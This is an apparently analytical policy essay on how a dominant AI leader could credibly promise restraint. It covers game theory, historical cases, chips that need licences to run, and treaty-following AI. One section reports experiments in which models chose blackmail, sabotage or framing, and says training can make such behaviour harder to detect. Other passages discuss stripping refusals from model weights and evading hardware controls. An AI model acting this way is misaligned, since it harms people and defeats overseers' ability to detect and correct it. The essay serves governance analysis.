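Only one side can have dominance, but Powell points out that two states could draw lots for an indivisible prize, at the same odds as a war. Both would prefer this to fighting because it avoids the damage. However, it is difficult to get the loser to accept the result.

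### Power shifts and type shifts

Patell and Guest describe two difficulties that AI makes worse. One is the power shift problem, in which a penalty large enough to restrain a leader now may be trivial to it later. Other states can refuse to deal with a government that breaks its word, but a dominant state may no longer need them. Voters at home may not object to a broken promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their country gains from it. Financial penalties also weaken as a country's economy grows. If a country deposits 10% of its annual output and its economy then grows tenfold, the deposit is worth only 1% of its output.

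For the same reason, past good conduct is weak evidence of future restraint. A state that behaved well while others could resist it has not shown how it would behave when they can't. Patell and Guest think a state would still have some reason to protect its reputation, since it might rather be admired than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough.

The other difficulty is the type shift problem. In game theory, a state's type is a set of characteristics that others cannot observe. Here, it is how much the state's decision-makers would want to use a decisive advantage against other countries. An election can change that, and so can the prospect of dominance. No official has ever held so much power, so rivals have no record to judge by and may assume the worst. Companies can change too. A board can replace its chief executive, and Anthropic's position on pausing became less clear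 between June and November 2026 under the same chief executive.

If a rival expects a restrained leader to become dominant, it will hold off from attacking only if

p ≤ c/V_B

where p is the chance that the leader turns aggressive in the meantime, c is what a war would cost the rival, and V_B is what the rival would lose to an aggressive leader. With the figures used earlier, 20 for a war and 100 for domination, the limit is 20%. Suppose each election has a 10% chance of bringing an aggressive government to power. The chance that at least one of the next two elections does so is 19%, and for the next three it is 27%. Even a government that everyone trusted could then reassure its rival only if the danger would be over within two elections.

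### A signalling game

A leader might try to prove its good intentions by doing something costly. Patell and Guest examine this with a game between a leader and a rival. The leader is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, but the rival knows only the odds. The game has three steps:

1. The leader learns its type and chooses a signal that costs m.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack.
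3. If the rival has not attacked, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Each side loses c in a war. If the leader exploits its advantage, the rival loses V_B, which is more than c. An aggressive leader gains V_D from exploiting its advantage, while a restrained leader gains nothing.

What the signal can achieve depends on when the leader takes the loss. A leader that sinks a cost takes the loss at the start, whatever happens afterwards, while one that ties its hands takes it only if it later exploits its advantage. The table shows the payoffs when c is 20 and both V_D and V_B are 100.

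| What happens | Aggressive leader, sunk cost | Aggressive leader, tied hands | Restrained leader, sunk cost | Restrained leader, tied hands | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | −20 − m | −20 | −20 − m | −20 | −20 |
| The leader exploits its advantage | 100 − m | 100 − m | −m | −m | −100 |
| The leader holds back | −m | 0 | −m | 0 | 0 |

A leader cannot prove that it will show restraint by spending money in advance. Suppose a rival will attack any leader that does not pay. A restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 120, because peace also gives it the chance to take 100 later. It would therefore match any sum a restrained leader would pay. The same is true of later instalments that the leader must pay whatever it does.

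Costly signals work better for threats. When a state mobilises its troops, others learn something, because a state that cared less about the dispute might not have paid for the mobilisation. With promises of restraint, the leader that gains most from seeming trustworthy is the one that least deserves trust. A leading company's spending on safety research may be valuable for other reasons, but it is not evidence that the company would respect a cap. (A sunk cost could still help a little if voters would be angrier about a broken promise that had also wasted their money.)

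Tying hands can work because it changes what the leader will want to do once it is dominant. An aggressive leader gets V_D − m if it exploits its advantage and zero if it holds back, so it holds back only if

m ≥ V_D

In the example, the penalty has to be at least 100. A penalty of 90 would still leave the aggressive leader a profit of 10, so it would give the rival no protection.

If the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint is large enough, both aggressive and non-aggressive leaders make the promise and keep it, so the rival does not need to know which kind it faces. It also never finds out. It could tell them apart only if the aggressive leader refused to promise, and in the basic game that never happens, because refusing means war and the aggressive leader does better to promise and then decide whether to comply.

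Patell and Guest find an exception if the aggressive leader is also afraid that a rival it spares will catch up. Let r be what holding back then costs it. The two kinds of leader behave differently if

V_D ≤ m − c and c ≤ r

With the same numbers, the penalty must be at least 120 and r at least 20. The aggressive leader then prefers an immediate war to being bound, so it refuses the penalty and reveals that it is aggressive. In practice, a refusal would be harder to interpret. In the game, only aggressive leaders are terrified that a rival will overtake them, but a restrained leader may also have this fear and might refuse because of it.

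### When the penalty may never arrive

In the game, a leader that breaks its promise always faces the penalty m. A dominant leader might escape it, for instance by intimidating whoever is supposed to enforce it. If the chance of enforcement is s, the leader's expected loss is only s·m, so the penalty has to be at least V_D/s.

| Chance that a dominant leader pays | Penalty needed if V_D is 100 |
|---|---|
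| 100% | 100 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 |

Penalties are limited, because a leader can't lose more than it has. If a leader with linear utility has accepted a cap of 60% of resources and could seize everything by breaking it, the threat of losing everything deters it only if that punishment is at least 40% likely. With logarithmic utility and the payoffs in Forethought's model, a chance of about 5.5% is enough, because the leader would gain little from the last 40% of resources and has a great deal to lose.

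The caution that makes a leader willing to accept a cap also makes the cap easier to enforce, but this depends on the punishment being ruinous. A punishment that took only half of what the cautious leader then owned would have to be about 74% likely to deter it. As a leader grows stronger, it also becomes harder to punish, and it may gain more from breaking its word.

### The Budapest Memorandum

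Ukraine gave up a nuclear arsenal in return for promises that carried no penalty for breaking them. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 strategic bombers on its territory. This was the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world, according to *The Budapest Memorandum* (Cruise, 2026). Russia, Britain and the United States made the promises in the *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), which they signed with Ukraine on December 5, 1994, and which accompanied Ukraine's entry into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

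In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States confirmed that they would respect Ukraine's independence and borders, and would not use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto, but only in case of aggression involving nuclear weapons. The signatories agreed to consult each other if questions arose about these commitments, but the memorandum contains no penalty for a breach. Ukraine had wanted security guarantees, but Euromaidan Press (2014) explains that these would have amounted to an alliance, which none of the three powers was prepared to enter.

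Russia and the United States reaffirmed the assurances in 2009 (Polskie Radio, 2025). In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and, Cruise reports, refused to attend the consultations Ukraine called. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations that October, but this did not make Russia comply. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

In the signalling game, m was close to zero. Both problems that Patell and Guest describe were also present. Boris Yeltsin signed for Russia, but Vladimir Putin was president when Russia seized Crimea. The deal also shifted power, because Russia had less to fear from a Ukraine without nuclear weapons.

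In an interview with Averre (2026), *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*, Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, rejects the idea that Ukraine should have kept its nuclear arsenal. Most of the infrastructure for maintaining the weapons was in Russia, and replacing it would have been hugely expensive. Pifer also doubts that NATO or the European Union would have engaged warmly with a nuclear-armed Ukraine. A rival that is falling behind in AI could face a similar choice between keeping leverage it will probably lose anyway and trading it for a promise that may be worth little.

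### Why elites shared the vote

Like a leading AI developer or state, nineteenth-century European elites had power but could not get others to believe their promises. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich gave the vote to poorer people, who would probably tax them, because they feared revolution. A promise to share their wealth would not have prevented one, because they could stop sharing as soon as the danger passed.

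In one model of why elites extend the vote, the poor can threaten revolution only in some years, and the elite pays them only in those years. The poor therefore can't rely on a promise of payment in other years. If they had the vote, they could set taxes every year. Suppose the elite can pay at most 10 a year, and the poor value a payment next year at 0.9 times the same payment now. To the poor, a revolution would be worth 50 and the vote 100. If a threat has just arisen and the chance of one in any later year is 10%, the elite's payments are worth only 19, so it has to extend the vote to prevent a revolution. If the chance is 80%, the payments are worth 82, and the elite can keep its power.

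A more frequent threat of revolution makes the elite less likely to share power, because the poor can rely on the elite's promises. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state long before it became a democracy in 1919.

In Britain, unrest preceded the main reforms. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The Reform Act of 1832 increased the electorate to 813,000. Another Reform Act in 1867, the year after riots in Hyde Park, increased it from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, although the First World War must account for some of the increase. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that Denmark, Luxembourg,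 Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

Elites may also have extended the vote because they came to believe in wider voting rights, because rival factions wanted new supporters, or because the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but think the threat of revolution mattered most in extending the vote to the poor. The commitment problem can also block reform altogether. Bad institutions can survive because nobody believes a ruler who promises to improve them, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) points out in explaining the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson.

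The vote was more convincing than a promise because it let people enforce later transfers themselves. Similarly, an AI leader could give its rivals computing power or votes over its decisions now, instead of promising them a share of its wealth later. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, because this may save it from attack. In the earlier example, the leader could not make a credible offer when its chance of winning a war was about to reach 90%. If it gave away enough strength to keep that chance at 80%, it could offer the rival 4.24, which the rival would accept. In Ukraine's deal, by contrast, the weaker side handed over power in return for the stronger side's promise.

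Even a transfer of power may not last. The model assumes that the elite can never take the vote back, but France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848 and took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850. A transfer protects the recipients only if they can defend their new power. The leader also takes a risk, because it may be unable to recover the power it gave away if its rival breaks the agreement.

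As the German case suggests, a leader could instead rely on promises as long as its rivals can regularly threaten it. But the rivals' leverage would shrink as the leader came to need fewer foreign suppliers, workers and soldiers. In the model, q would fall towards zero, and a promise of yearly payments would eventually be worth little more than the first payment.

### When partial credibility is enough

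Patell and Guest still see hope for restraint, because a rival that is unsure of the leader's prospects and intentions needs only enough reassurance to keep it from attacking. Suppose the rival would lose 20 in a war and 100 if the leader dominated it. The promise then has to bring the chance of domination down to 20%. If the rival is certain that the leader will become dominant, and thinks the leader is 60% likely to be aggressive, the promise must be able to stop an aggressive leader two times out of three. If the rival thinks dominance is only 40% likely, the chance of domination is 24% even without a promise, so a promise that would work one time in six is enough.

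Patell and Guest also hope that several weak measures could be convincing together. Three measures that would each stop an aggressive leader one time in three would reduce a 60% risk to about 18%, if each could work even when the others failed. This may be too optimistic, because a leader strong enough to ignore one measure might be able to ignore them all.

A rival might sign a cap without fully trusting the leader. In Forethought's model, a rival with a 10% chance of winning would accept an offer of 40% of all resources even if it thought there was only an 11% chance that the leader would honour the deal, because it would probably lose a race. This assumes that a broken deal is no worse for the rival than losing the race. A rival with an even chance of winning, offered half of all resources, would have to be at least 54% confident that the leader would keep its word. A cap between near-equals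 therefore needs much more credible promises than one between a clear leader and a distant rival.

As AI improves, rivals will get a better idea, perhaps soon, of whether a decisive advantage is possible and who is close to one. If what they learn alarms them, promises that once reassured them may no longer be enough. The leader would then have to accept tighter limits just as it was gaining the power to do without an agreement.

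## Technical ways to bind a leader in advance

A leader could avoid this problem by accepting a binding cap early, while its rivals can still insist on one. Researchers have proposed devices meant to keep working after the leader stops wanting to comply. Some would take something valuable from a leader that broke the cap, and others would make the cap very hard to break. Most are still only proposals. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept the strongest devices today, and they examine these devices for a future in which preventive war looks much more likely.

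### Chips held in another country

In an escrow, a third party holds something valuable and hands it back only if the owner keeps a promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and keep using them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

A deposit of money would have to exceed everything the leader could gain by breaking its word, but a deposit of chips can be smaller because losing them also makes dominance harder to achieve. Suppose the leader has 60 units of computing power, its rival has 40, and a neutral country houses 20 of the leader's units. If the leader breaks the cap and the host destroys those 20, each side has 40. If the host would let the rival use the chips instead, a deposit of 10 is enough, because both sides would then have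 50. A leader with 80 units to its rival's 20 would have to place 60 abroad if the host would destroy them, or 30 if the host would let the rival use them.

A fixed number of chips, like a fixed sum of money, would matter less to the leader as it grew, so the agreement should set the proportion of its chips that go abroad. Patell and Guest also consider deposits of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, but few governments would give up a chance at world domination to avoid losing them.

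The host can keep the staked chips indefinitely, since the leader can use them where they are. Returning them on a fixed date would defeat the purpose of the stake, because an aggressive leader could wait until it had them back and then break the cap. Alternatively, the host could return them a set time after the leader's AI reached an agreed level. Rivals would then have a period of relative safety in which to catch up or negotiate something more durable.

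The host holds the chips but not what the leader learns by using them. The leader could train a much better model abroad, copy it home and only then break the cap. The leader would have fewer chips to run the model on, but a good enough model might make up for that.

Finding a host country is also difficult. The rival may doubt that an American ally would seize American chips, while the leader may fear that a neutral country would seize them even if the leader had kept the agreement, or steal the models running on them. Some chips can already hide what they are computing from the hardware's owner. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) judges that this protection needs more research before governments can rely on it to police advanced AI.

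A dominant leader might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to attack the rival and seize the chips at the same time. If it had an 80% chance of disabling its rival and a 70% chance of capturing the chips intact, and these outcomes were independent, it would have only a 56% chance of doing both.

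The two attacks probably wouldn't be independent, since the same superior AI would plan both. That AI might also already be running in the host's data centres, where it would be well placed to sabotage the host's controls. The host would need a way to destroy the chips without software, such as explosives and a guard with a switch. It would also have to be willing to use that method against a country that had just shown it could crush a great power.

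### Chips that need permission to run

Another approach builds the limit into the chips, wherever they are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. Everything that goes into or out of the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can certify to outsiders what the AI chip has been doing and enforce rules about what it may do.

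Governments could enforce a simple cap on each side's total computing power without special hardware, by tracking chips from the factories that make them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would use hardware to enforce limits on what developers do with the chips, such as the size of a model or the amount of computation used to train it. These limits become less restrictive over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. A limit on what the finished AI can do would be stricter, but it requires tests that a determined developer cannot cheat on.

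The guarantee processor could enforce the rules by disabling the AI chip unless it regularly received a licence signed by other countries. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a three-month licence. If the leader exceeded its share, the other countries would refuse to renew its licences. Ansari describes a scheme in which a chip without a licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. A leader with 60 units of computing power would then have the equivalent of 0.6, against its rival's 40.

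A leader could not expect to dominate from that position, so it would gain from breaking the cap only if it could win before its licences ran out. If AI had sped up research tenfold, three months would be enough for two and a half years' worth of progress. Licences should therefore get shorter as AI improves, even though frequent renewals are a nuisance for data centre operators.

If a licence needs only one major power's signature, the leader can license itself, but if every power has to sign, any of them can shut down the leader's economy over an unrelated quarrel. Aarne and Petrie propose a compromise for the rules that the chips enforce. All of the approving states must agree to change the rules, but if they can't agree, a majority can extend the existing ones. A similar procedure might work for licences under a cap, provided that the leader and its allies did not form a majority.

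### Ways round the hardware

A leader that wanted to escape the cap could tamper with its chips or manufacture new ones without guarantee processors. Making new ones takes time, so Aarne and Petrie expect others would have a chance to react. They add that countries could spread the supply chain so that no state could make advanced chips alone.

Tampering is harder to rule out, partly because each side may suspect the other of planting a flaw in the design. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One remedy is to give each AI chip two guarantee processors, one made by each side, and to lock the chip if their outputs differ.

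Inspectors could also take finished devices apart at random. If a country slipped 1,000 doctored chips into production and inspectors tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 3,000, the chance rises to 95%. So sampling is good at exposing cheating on the scale a secret training programme would need. It does little against a thief copying one powerful model out of the system, because a single compromised chip may be enough.

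Aarne and Petrie worry most that one state could secretly find a flaw that frees all its chips from the rules. It could then refuse to sign any update, so that the old rules still applied to everyone else. This possibility alone might make binding rules unacceptable to major powers. Partly for this reason, they think it may be more stable to use the hardware only to verify what each side is doing. The others could then abandon the agreement as soon as they detected a breach, which would leave the cheating state with a smaller lead.

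Ansari similarly argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as it reveals tampering to inspectors. That standard is sensible while other countries can still respond, but evidence of tampering no longer protects anyone once a leader is strong enough to ignore them. The leader would also have the world's best AI for finding flaws in the chips.

### How ready the hardware is

Ansari rates 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI. Inspecting data centres, monitoring their power use and controlling chip exports are all possible now. Off-switches built into chips, and meters that count a chip's computations, still need research and development. A system in which several governments must approve a training run before it can start is speculative, and nobody has built a prototype.

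Fitting an off-switch onto an AI chip is much easier than securing it against a government that has the chip in its own laboratory. One design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, so that disabling a few of them would not disable the off-switch. Each circuit has fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1% of Nvidia's H100 chip.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a full system for limiting what chips do, and another four years to deploy it widely. If they started now, the system would be in wide use sometime between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a faster route, in which an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million could deploy a first version in two to four years if the parts were easy to add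 to existing equipment. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait until chip designers built the parts into new products.

Little of this work seems to be under way. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an undated forum post, reports that an early prototype worked in a demonstration in November 2024, but that there were no active projects to build the full design when the post was written. The companies that could build such hardware have little commercial reason to do so.

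Old chips without controls may be less of a problem than they seem, because if the world's computing power doubles every year, the chips in use when the controls arrive will supply only a sixteenth of the total four years later. The greater danger of delay is losing the chance to require controls on all new advanced chips. That is feasible today because only a few companies can make them, but Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than the research would take.

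### Weapons that can only defend

A leader could also reassure its rivals by building weapons that cannot be used to start a war. Patell and Guest call these active shields, an idea they take from a 1987 work by Eric Drexler. Sensors and software would keep the weapons locked unless they detected an attack on the leader. No penalty would be needed to deter the leader from striking first with these weapons, because they would not fire.

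Rivals could rely on weapon locks to restrain a leader only if most of the leader's arsenal had them, and if the rivals were sure that nobody could remove the locks or build unlocked replacements. Governments already lock their nuclear weapons to stop unauthorised use by a rogue officer, but a government that holds the codes can still use the weapons.

The software also has to resist deception by either side. The leader might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, while an adversary might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Patell and Guest point out that each side would push for criteria that it secretly knew how to fool. A simpler lock might disable a missile when it entered an adversary's airspace, since detecting the missile's location is easier than judging who started a war. But the missile could then never strike the adversary, so it wouldn't work as a deterrent.

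Aarne and Petrie imagine a drone whose AI distinguishes attack from defence and refuses to take part in attacks. They call this one of their most speculative ideas. A chip may have trouble detecting even that it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

Even a weapon that can only defend may make an attack by other means more tempting. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear warheads and the leader's missile defences can stop 90% of them. If the rival fires all 300, 30 get through, which would be appalling for any leader. But if the leader first destroys 80% of the warheads by sabotage, only 6 of the remaining 60 get through. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised this danger when they agreed to limit missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. As Forethought notes, the treaty kept both sides vulnerable so that neither would gain much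 by attacking.

### Automatic loss of key assets

An active shield stays locked until someone attacks its owner, whereas automatic degradation locks or destroys the leader's own assets if the leader attacks someone or exceeds its cap. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that would cut power to crucial military data centres. Forethought suggests that each side could put AI in charge of such a system and let the other side inspect it. The AI could match the damage to the size of the breach.

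Automatic punishment could deter even a leader whose rivals were helpless, because no one would need to be strong enough to impose it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a partial precedent. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so a permanent member could not use its veto to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025 and the sanctions formally returned, but enforcement still depended on governments, and Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions.

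A power switch would not need governments to enforce the cap, but it could go off by mistake. If a system has a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 26%. Few governments would accept that risk if the penalty were the destruction of their main data centres. A temporary lock would be easier to accept but would deter less. If the leader's data centres shut down for 90 days, a rival seven months behind would make up only three months of the gap. The parties could agree on a way to call off a mistaken punishment, but a dominant leader might be able to force them to call off a justified one.

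Rivals would have a reason to set off the system. Patell and Guest compare this with fooling an active shield. An attacker keeps a shield locked by hiding a real attack, and jamming the sensors may be enough. Triggering degradation requires faking an attack, perhaps by forging authenticated messages, which may be harder. With physical sensors such as radar, though, faking an attack may be easier than hiding one.

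The leader would also control the switch and the assets. Even if the system looked right, inspectors might not know whether it would work against its owner. Forethought therefore considers an outside enforcer, an impartial military that the United States and China would build jointly. AI bound to enforce their deal would run it, and it would be strong enough to deter either country from breaking the deal.

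A joint force strong enough to enforce a cap has never been feasible, because whoever captured it could rule everyone else. Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. But if two countries could build AI that trustworthy, they would already have solved most of the problem, and if they trusted it wrongly, they would have created an army that neither could control.

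### AI that obeys the law against its owner's wishes

As AI takes over the work of soldiers, officials and lawyers, a leader will need its AI's help to break a cap. Cullen O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 3* argues that AI that refuses to break the law would make promises about the future much easier to believe.

In his example, companies X and Y are both close to building AGI. They consider splitting the profits and accepting common safety measures, so that neither has to race. But X fears that Y will build an AI agent whose goal is to maximise the value of Y's shares. The agent could create a second agent that secretly earned money and posted cheques straight to Y's shareholders. The money would never pass through Y's accounts, so X would struggle to claim its part. Y's agent might also corrupt the courts. X foresees all this and turns down the deal.

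O'Keefe proposes a contract with six terms:

- Every sufficiently advanced AI agent that either company trains, uses, benefits from or deploys will follow the law.
- Each company may have the other's agents and their development inspected by a neutral third party that is bound to confidentiality.
- Each company will instruct its agents to assume that the agreement binds them.
- Each company will generally make all of its agents give full effect to the agreement.
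- In legal disputes between them, neither company will use AI to its advantage unless the other has free and equal access to the same technology.
- Any ambiguity counts in favour of tighter constraints on the agents and their owners.

Under this contract, Y's agent would refuse to hide the money or bribe a judge. The rule about legal disputes is meant to stop a company with far better AI lawyers than its rival's from breaking the agreement and still winning in court. O'Keefe accepts that the contract would probably have loopholes.

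The law itself may be bad. A reader objected that a law-following AI in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis because the law required it. The same reader asked whose law an AI should follow when it works across borders. O'Keefe agreed that both questions are difficult and the second is far from settled. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a later article on the same idea, argues for dealing with such questions anyway, because AI agents as competent as human experts would be increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them.

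The two companies can rely on laws that neither of them makes, but a leading state makes its own, so its law-following AI would obey whatever the government enacted. *Treaty-Following AI* adapts the idea for states by proposing AI agents that carry out their government's instructions except where doing so would breach a treaty. A government can't rewrite a treaty alone, though it can usually withdraw from one. A treaty meant to bind a leader would therefore have to require the AI to keep obeying it after a withdrawal, at least long enough for others to prepare.

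A modest version could start now. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, for instance in the United Nations Charter. Patell and Guest suggest writing that principle into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. They think this would be a useful signal even if people in the United States could easily get around it. It would become a guarantee only if every American AI always refused to help undermine another country.

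Such a guarantee would have to cover more than military planning. An AI that refused to plan an invasion might still discover a new material or a better battery that the army could use. But if the AI refused all research with possible military uses, the leader would lose many of the benefits it wanted AI for. Other countries would also need to know that the AI systems they had inspected would refuse, and that the leader had no others. The second is probably harder to confirm, because it means ruling out secret data centres.

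### Whether training binds behaviour

A treaty-following AI is only as reliable as the training that makes it follow the treaty. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how far such training carries over to new situations. They put Anthropic's models in fictional dilemmas in which blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime would help them reach a goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, and still did so 15% of the time after training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas.

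Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values worked much better, cutting the rate of misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set cut it to about 1%. But training directly on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. This failure would be especially serious for a cap, because an AI could pass every test inspectors knew about and still misbehave.

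Kutasov and colleagues had more success when they trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This did as well on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much training data, and did best on the audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and stories about AI behaving admirably cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Teaching an AI the reasons for a rule therefore seems to work better than training it on particular cases.

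Other findings are less hopeful. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, in realistic conversations and tasks, a model trained partway through its development on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about misbehaving AI. Kutasov and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test, hardly ever resorted to blackmail during the test, but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

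These results come from different models and kinds of training, so they don't directly contradict one another. Together they suggest that developers can make bad behaviour much rarer but cannot yet guarantee that an AI will follow a rule in a new situation, such as the first serious attempt to break a cap.

A cap would also test an AI more harshly than any of these experiments did. Kutasov and colleagues measured whether an AI would do harm that nobody had asked for. A treaty-following AI would have to refuse an owner who kept asking it to break the treaty. If it gave in to 1% of requests, and each attempt were independent, the owner would have an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts.

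Patell and Guest note that anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. Treaty-following AI would therefore also need safeguards in the hardware. Aarne and Petrie describe chips on which a government could run a model without being able to extract its weights or remove its safeguards. If all of the leader's chips worked this way, the leader would have to break into them before it could retrain the AI.

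### The succession problem

A leader might keep the restrictions on its current AI but use that AI to help build a new one without them. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem. It also affects weapons and automatic penalties, since a leader could design replacements without the locks or triggers. The problem gets worse as AI does more AI research, because one generation might follow the last within months and few people would understand every change.

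The obvious remedy is an AI that helps build a successor only if the successor follows the same rule, including for its own successors. But even a small chance of failure in each generation adds up. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on the rule intact, the rule has about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. At 99%, the chance is about 90%. No experiment has yet shown that developers can achieve either figure.

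The rule would also have to cover indirect help. A bound AI might write ordinary software or improve a chip design that engineers later used to train an unbound model. The leader's researchers could divide a forbidden project into harmless-looking pieces, but an AI that refused all work that could help train an unbound model would be nearly useless for research.

Patell and Guest suggest that trying to build systems without the triggers could itself set off an automatic penalty. This works only if someone detects the attempt. Hardware limits are less vulnerable to this problem, because any successor system still has to run on chips. A leader with AI good enough to design and manufacture its own chips could escape those limits too, but it would need factories, which are harder to hide than a training run.

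### The danger of binding too well

Nobody can correct a rule that no leader can remove. Patell and Guest point out that developers need to be able to change an AI's aims if they find a mistake, and that an AI built to preserve a rule through every generation would resist some changes. The same technique could preserve a dictator's orders as easily as respect for sovereignty.

Even well-meant terms might look foolish later. Forethought compares early agreements about the future to the contracts that societies do not let children sign, because children cannot yet appreciate what they are giving up. A cap on computing power agreed in 2027 might limit the wrong thing by 2035. One safeguard is to let a future AI, chosen in advance, cancel a deal if it judges that the parties should have known it was unwise. But this gives enormous power to whoever can influence that AI.

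Countries may want their chips to have a minimum level of service that no one can ever take away, in case other countries abuse their power to withhold licences. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that if such a permanent setting had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation.

A better aim is a cap that the parties can change only if all of them agree. The requirement for unanimous approval of new chip rules does this, but it lets any party block repairs. It also gives no say to countries outside the agreement, or to citizens whose governments might agree to tighten controls on them.

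### How the devices compare

Escrow and treaty-following AI could begin with existing technology, but only in weak forms. Licensed chips look like the strongest option if engineers can make them secure in time, and they would also protect treaty-following AI from retraining.

| Device | Readiness in December 2026 | Size of the penalty | Whether it works once the leader is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
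| Chips held abroad | Usable with existing chips, but untested | Whatever proportion of its chips the leader places abroad | Only if the host can destroy the chips before the leader captures them |
| Chips that need licences | Early prototype; wide use of secure versions probably five or more years away | Up to 99% of the leader's computing power | Until the leader breaks the controls or makes enough chips without them |
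| Defence-only weapons | Speculative, apart from simple limits on location | None, because the weapons do not fire | Only if the leader has no other means of attack |
| Automatic loss of assets | Speculative | Whatever the parties agree, from a short shutdown to destruction | Possibly, unless the leader disables the trigger first |
| Law-following or treaty-following AI | Training reduces bad behaviour but does not reliably prevent it | Loss of the AI's help with the breach | Only if the leader cannot retrain the AI or build an unbound successor |

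## Laws, charters and boards that bind a leader from within

Most of the hardware that could enforce a cap does not exist yet, but every leader already has to work through other people. A leader is less likely to break its word if several people with different interests have to agree first than if one person can decide. AI companies have tried to bind themselves this way with charters, boards and published policies. So far, they have usually loosened the limits they controlled alone once those limits threatened to become expensive.

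### Why a group finds it harder to cheat

If a leader needs the consent of five officials to exceed its cap, and each is independently 80% likely to give it, the chance that all five agree is about 33%. But officials in one company or government seldom decide independently. If all five fear the same rival or own the same shares, an argument that persuades one will probably persuade the others, and the chance that all agree may be close to 80%. Dividing control helps most when the people who share it want different things and don't owe their jobs to one another.

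People who can't block a breach may still expose it. If 50 people have to know about a secret project and each is 3% likely to report it, the chance that somebody does is 78%. If AI does most of the work and only five people need to know, the chance falls to 14%.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that once AI can automate research, developers should have controls that restrict even their chief executives. Anthropic says it can't promise to adopt such controls alone, but it plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff. This might partly make up for having fewer employees who could witness misconduct, provided that the chief executive does not control who sees the results.

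### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit's control to raise money, but capped investors' returns. OpenAI (2019) explained that the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now".

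OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote on payouts to investors. The profit cap limited in advance what investors and employees could gain if the company became dominant, but it did not limit OpenAI's power.

In May 2025 Altman told employees in a letter, which OpenAI (2025) published, that everyone would get ordinary stock instead. He argued that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did with many strong companies competing. He also expected OpenAI to need hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions.

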